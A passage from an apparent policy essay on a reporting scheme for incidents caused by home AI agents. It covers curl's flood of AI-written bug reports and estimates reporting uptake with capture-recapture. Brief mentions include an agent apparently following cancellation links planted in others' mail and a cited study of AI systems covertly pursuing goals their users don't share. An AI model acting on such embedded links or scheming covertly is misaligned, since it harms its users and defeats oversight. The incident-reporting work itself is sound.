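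With these precautions, drafting seems worth trying for the technical part of the form. The operator should still write the short account, partly because the analyst needs to know what Ines thought she had asked for, and the log may not show that.

### What curl learned from AI-written reports

Making reports quick to write also makes false reports quick to write. The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, have already dealt with this problem. From 2019 they paid people who found security flaws. The share of reports that described a real vulnerability had been above 15 percent but fell below 5 percent in 2025 as people submitted unchecked text from AI tools, according to *The pressure* and other posts on the blog of Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder.

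One report from May 2025 looked convincing. It described an attack on curl's handling of a network protocol and included output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. The function it named did not exist, and the debugger output was fake. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, recounts how Stenberg tried several defenses:

- Asking reporters to declare whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it.
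- Banning offenders failed because they could open new accounts.
- Public shaming worked to some degree, but did not stop the flood.

Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. It also moved from HackerOne to GitHub's reporting system, but went back in March, partly because GitHub emailed the full text of each report and gave the team no way to exchange private comments. The bad reports then largely disappeared. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that almost every report now involved AI, but that most were very good and the share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back to 15 or 16 percent. Ending payments may have helped, but the AI tools had also improved, so curl's experience can't show how much each contributed.

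Good reports exhausted the maintainers too. They arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, more than one a day, and each needed a careful response. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 to recover. Stenberg calls this possibly their best decision in a long while in *What the bliss taught us* (2026). The maintainers feared an avalanche of reports when they reopened, but received seven in the first week, one of which described a real vulnerability (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*).

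A scheme for operators could adopt some of this. It shouldn't pay for reports. It needn't ask whether AI wrote them, because dishonest people will lie and honest ones may have used AI sensibly. A word limit would save time, since Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025*, complained of a report that ran to 736 lines. The scheme should also ask for facts and let analysts judge severity, because machine-written reports can be correct and still make a problem sound worse than it is. When an AI scanner produced 45 findings about curl, the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and considered 36 ordinary bugs (*curl on OSS-Scanner*).

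Other defenses would conflict with protecting reporters. Curl requires an account and publishes every report after handling it, including the bad ones. An anonymous scheme has no accounts to ban and can't shame senders by publishing their reports. Stenberg also rejected charging a fee, because international payments are troublesome and some people with real findings would not pay. A card payment would also reveal Ines's name. The scheme could instead limit how quickly reports arrive from one connection, storing its address only briefly, or make each sender's computer solve a puzzle that takes a minute, though neither would stop a determined attacker with many computers.

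If operators had ten days to report, it would be a bad idea for the recipient to close for a month. Its website could keep issuing dated codes while the analysts were on holiday, so that nobody lost a waiver because of the closure.

Curl's maintainers can also test a claim by looking at the code, whereas nobody can rerun what happened at the clinic last Tuesday. But an analyst can test whether the hazard exists without establishing that the event happened. If OpenClaw does follow cancellation links in other people's mail, the warning is worth publishing even if Ines made up the stranger. Analysts could label each report by its support: an account alone, an account with a log, outside evidence that the event occurred, or a successful test of the hazard.

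The workload looks manageable for a small scheme. If 100 genuine reports arrive in a year and only one report in 20 is genuine, analysts would have to read 2,000 reports. At 15 minutes each, that would take 500 hours, or roughly a third of one person's working year. The short form makes this possible because analysts can discard most hoaxes and duplicates without opening a log.

### Estimating what share of incidents people report

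Anyone trying to measure uptake can use *capture-recapture* to estimate the number of agent incidents from two incomplete lists. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see what share has marks.

Suppose that in one year the scheme receives 120 genuine incidents from home operators, researchers find 200 in public posts, and 12 appear on both lists. The scheme therefore holds 12 of the 200 public incidents, or 6 percent. If the public incidents are typical in this respect, the scheme holds 6 percent of all incidents. Its 120 reports would then represent a total of

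120 × 200 / 12 = 2,000

The two lists together contain 308 different incidents, so about 1,700 would be on neither.

With only twelve matches, the estimate is rough. *Hepatitis A surveillance*, a study of how many cases of the disease two health registers missed, uses a version of the formula that corrects for small samples. This version adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, which gives a total of about 1,870 incidents. The study's formula for a 95 percent confidence interval gives a range of roughly 970 to 2,770. Even if the method's assumptions hold, uptake could be anywhere from about 4 to 12 percent.

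The most important assumption is *independence*, which means that appearing on one list does not make an incident more or less likely to appear on the other. This could easily fail here, because some operators like to talk about their agents and might both post and report, while others might use a confidential scheme because they would never post. The table shows how the estimate would change, using the same 120 reports, 200 posts and 12 matches.

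| How often people who don't post report | True number of incidents | True uptake |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent, half as often as people who post | 3,800 | 3.2 percent |
| 6 percent, the same as people who post | 2,000 | 6 percent |
| 12 percent, twice as often | 1,100 | 10.9 percent |

If the same incidents tend to appear on both lists, the method underestimates the total and makes the scheme look more successful than it is. If people tend to choose one or the other, the method overestimates the total and makes the scheme look worse than it is. Both patterns are plausible, and the two lists alone can't show which is present. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of work deaths in Norway, likewise notes that researchers cannot directly test whether two sources are independent.

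A third list would help. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends at least three lists, because researchers need an additional source to assess whether the others depend on each other. For home agents, the third could come from a survey that asks a random sample of operators about incidents and whether they posted or reported them. It would reach people who normally keep quiet, though some of them might not disclose incidents in the survey either.

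The public list has to be large and cover the same kinds of incidents as the scheme's. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) built a large one for *Scheming in the wild*. They collected more than 183,420 transcripts of conversations with AI systems that people had shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026, and found 698 incidents related to scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its users don't share. They removed usernames and merged duplicate reports. Somebody would have to remove incidents at companies and add ordinary accidents like Ines's before comparing their list with the scheme's. Smaller collections would be less useful. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 cases, so at 6 percent uptake only two or three would match, and the estimated total would be 2,640 with two matches but 1,760 with three.

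Incident databases are a poor substitute because they depend on media coverage and, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes, overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found that most contributors to the AI Incident Database submit incidents they have read about in articles. That database and a collection of news reports are therefore far from independent lists. Both lists also have to cover the same months, since the number of incidents can change quickly. According to OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), one observatory counted over 300 incidents in July, nearly double June's total.

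Privacy protections make matching difficult. If the scheme has removed the clinic and the date from Ines's report, nobody can tell whether a public post describes the same cancellation. Missing four of the 12 matches would raise the estimated total from 2,000 to 3,000. Analysts could match the reports before deleting these details, and keep only a note of whether each report had a match.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) shows how badly inexact matching can affect this method. Theodoro used several incomplete logs to estimate how many actions an agent had taken. In one test environment, the 95 percent interval contained the true number in about 95 percent of trials when exact identification numbers linked the records, but in only 40 percent when Theodoro matched them by what the actions had done. Nothing in the results revealed the problem. Incident reports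 and public posts have no shared identification numbers, so researchers would have to match them in the less reliable way.

None of the lists can include incidents that operators never noticed, so the method can at best estimate uptake among the incidents they did notice. Uptake among all incidents must be lower.
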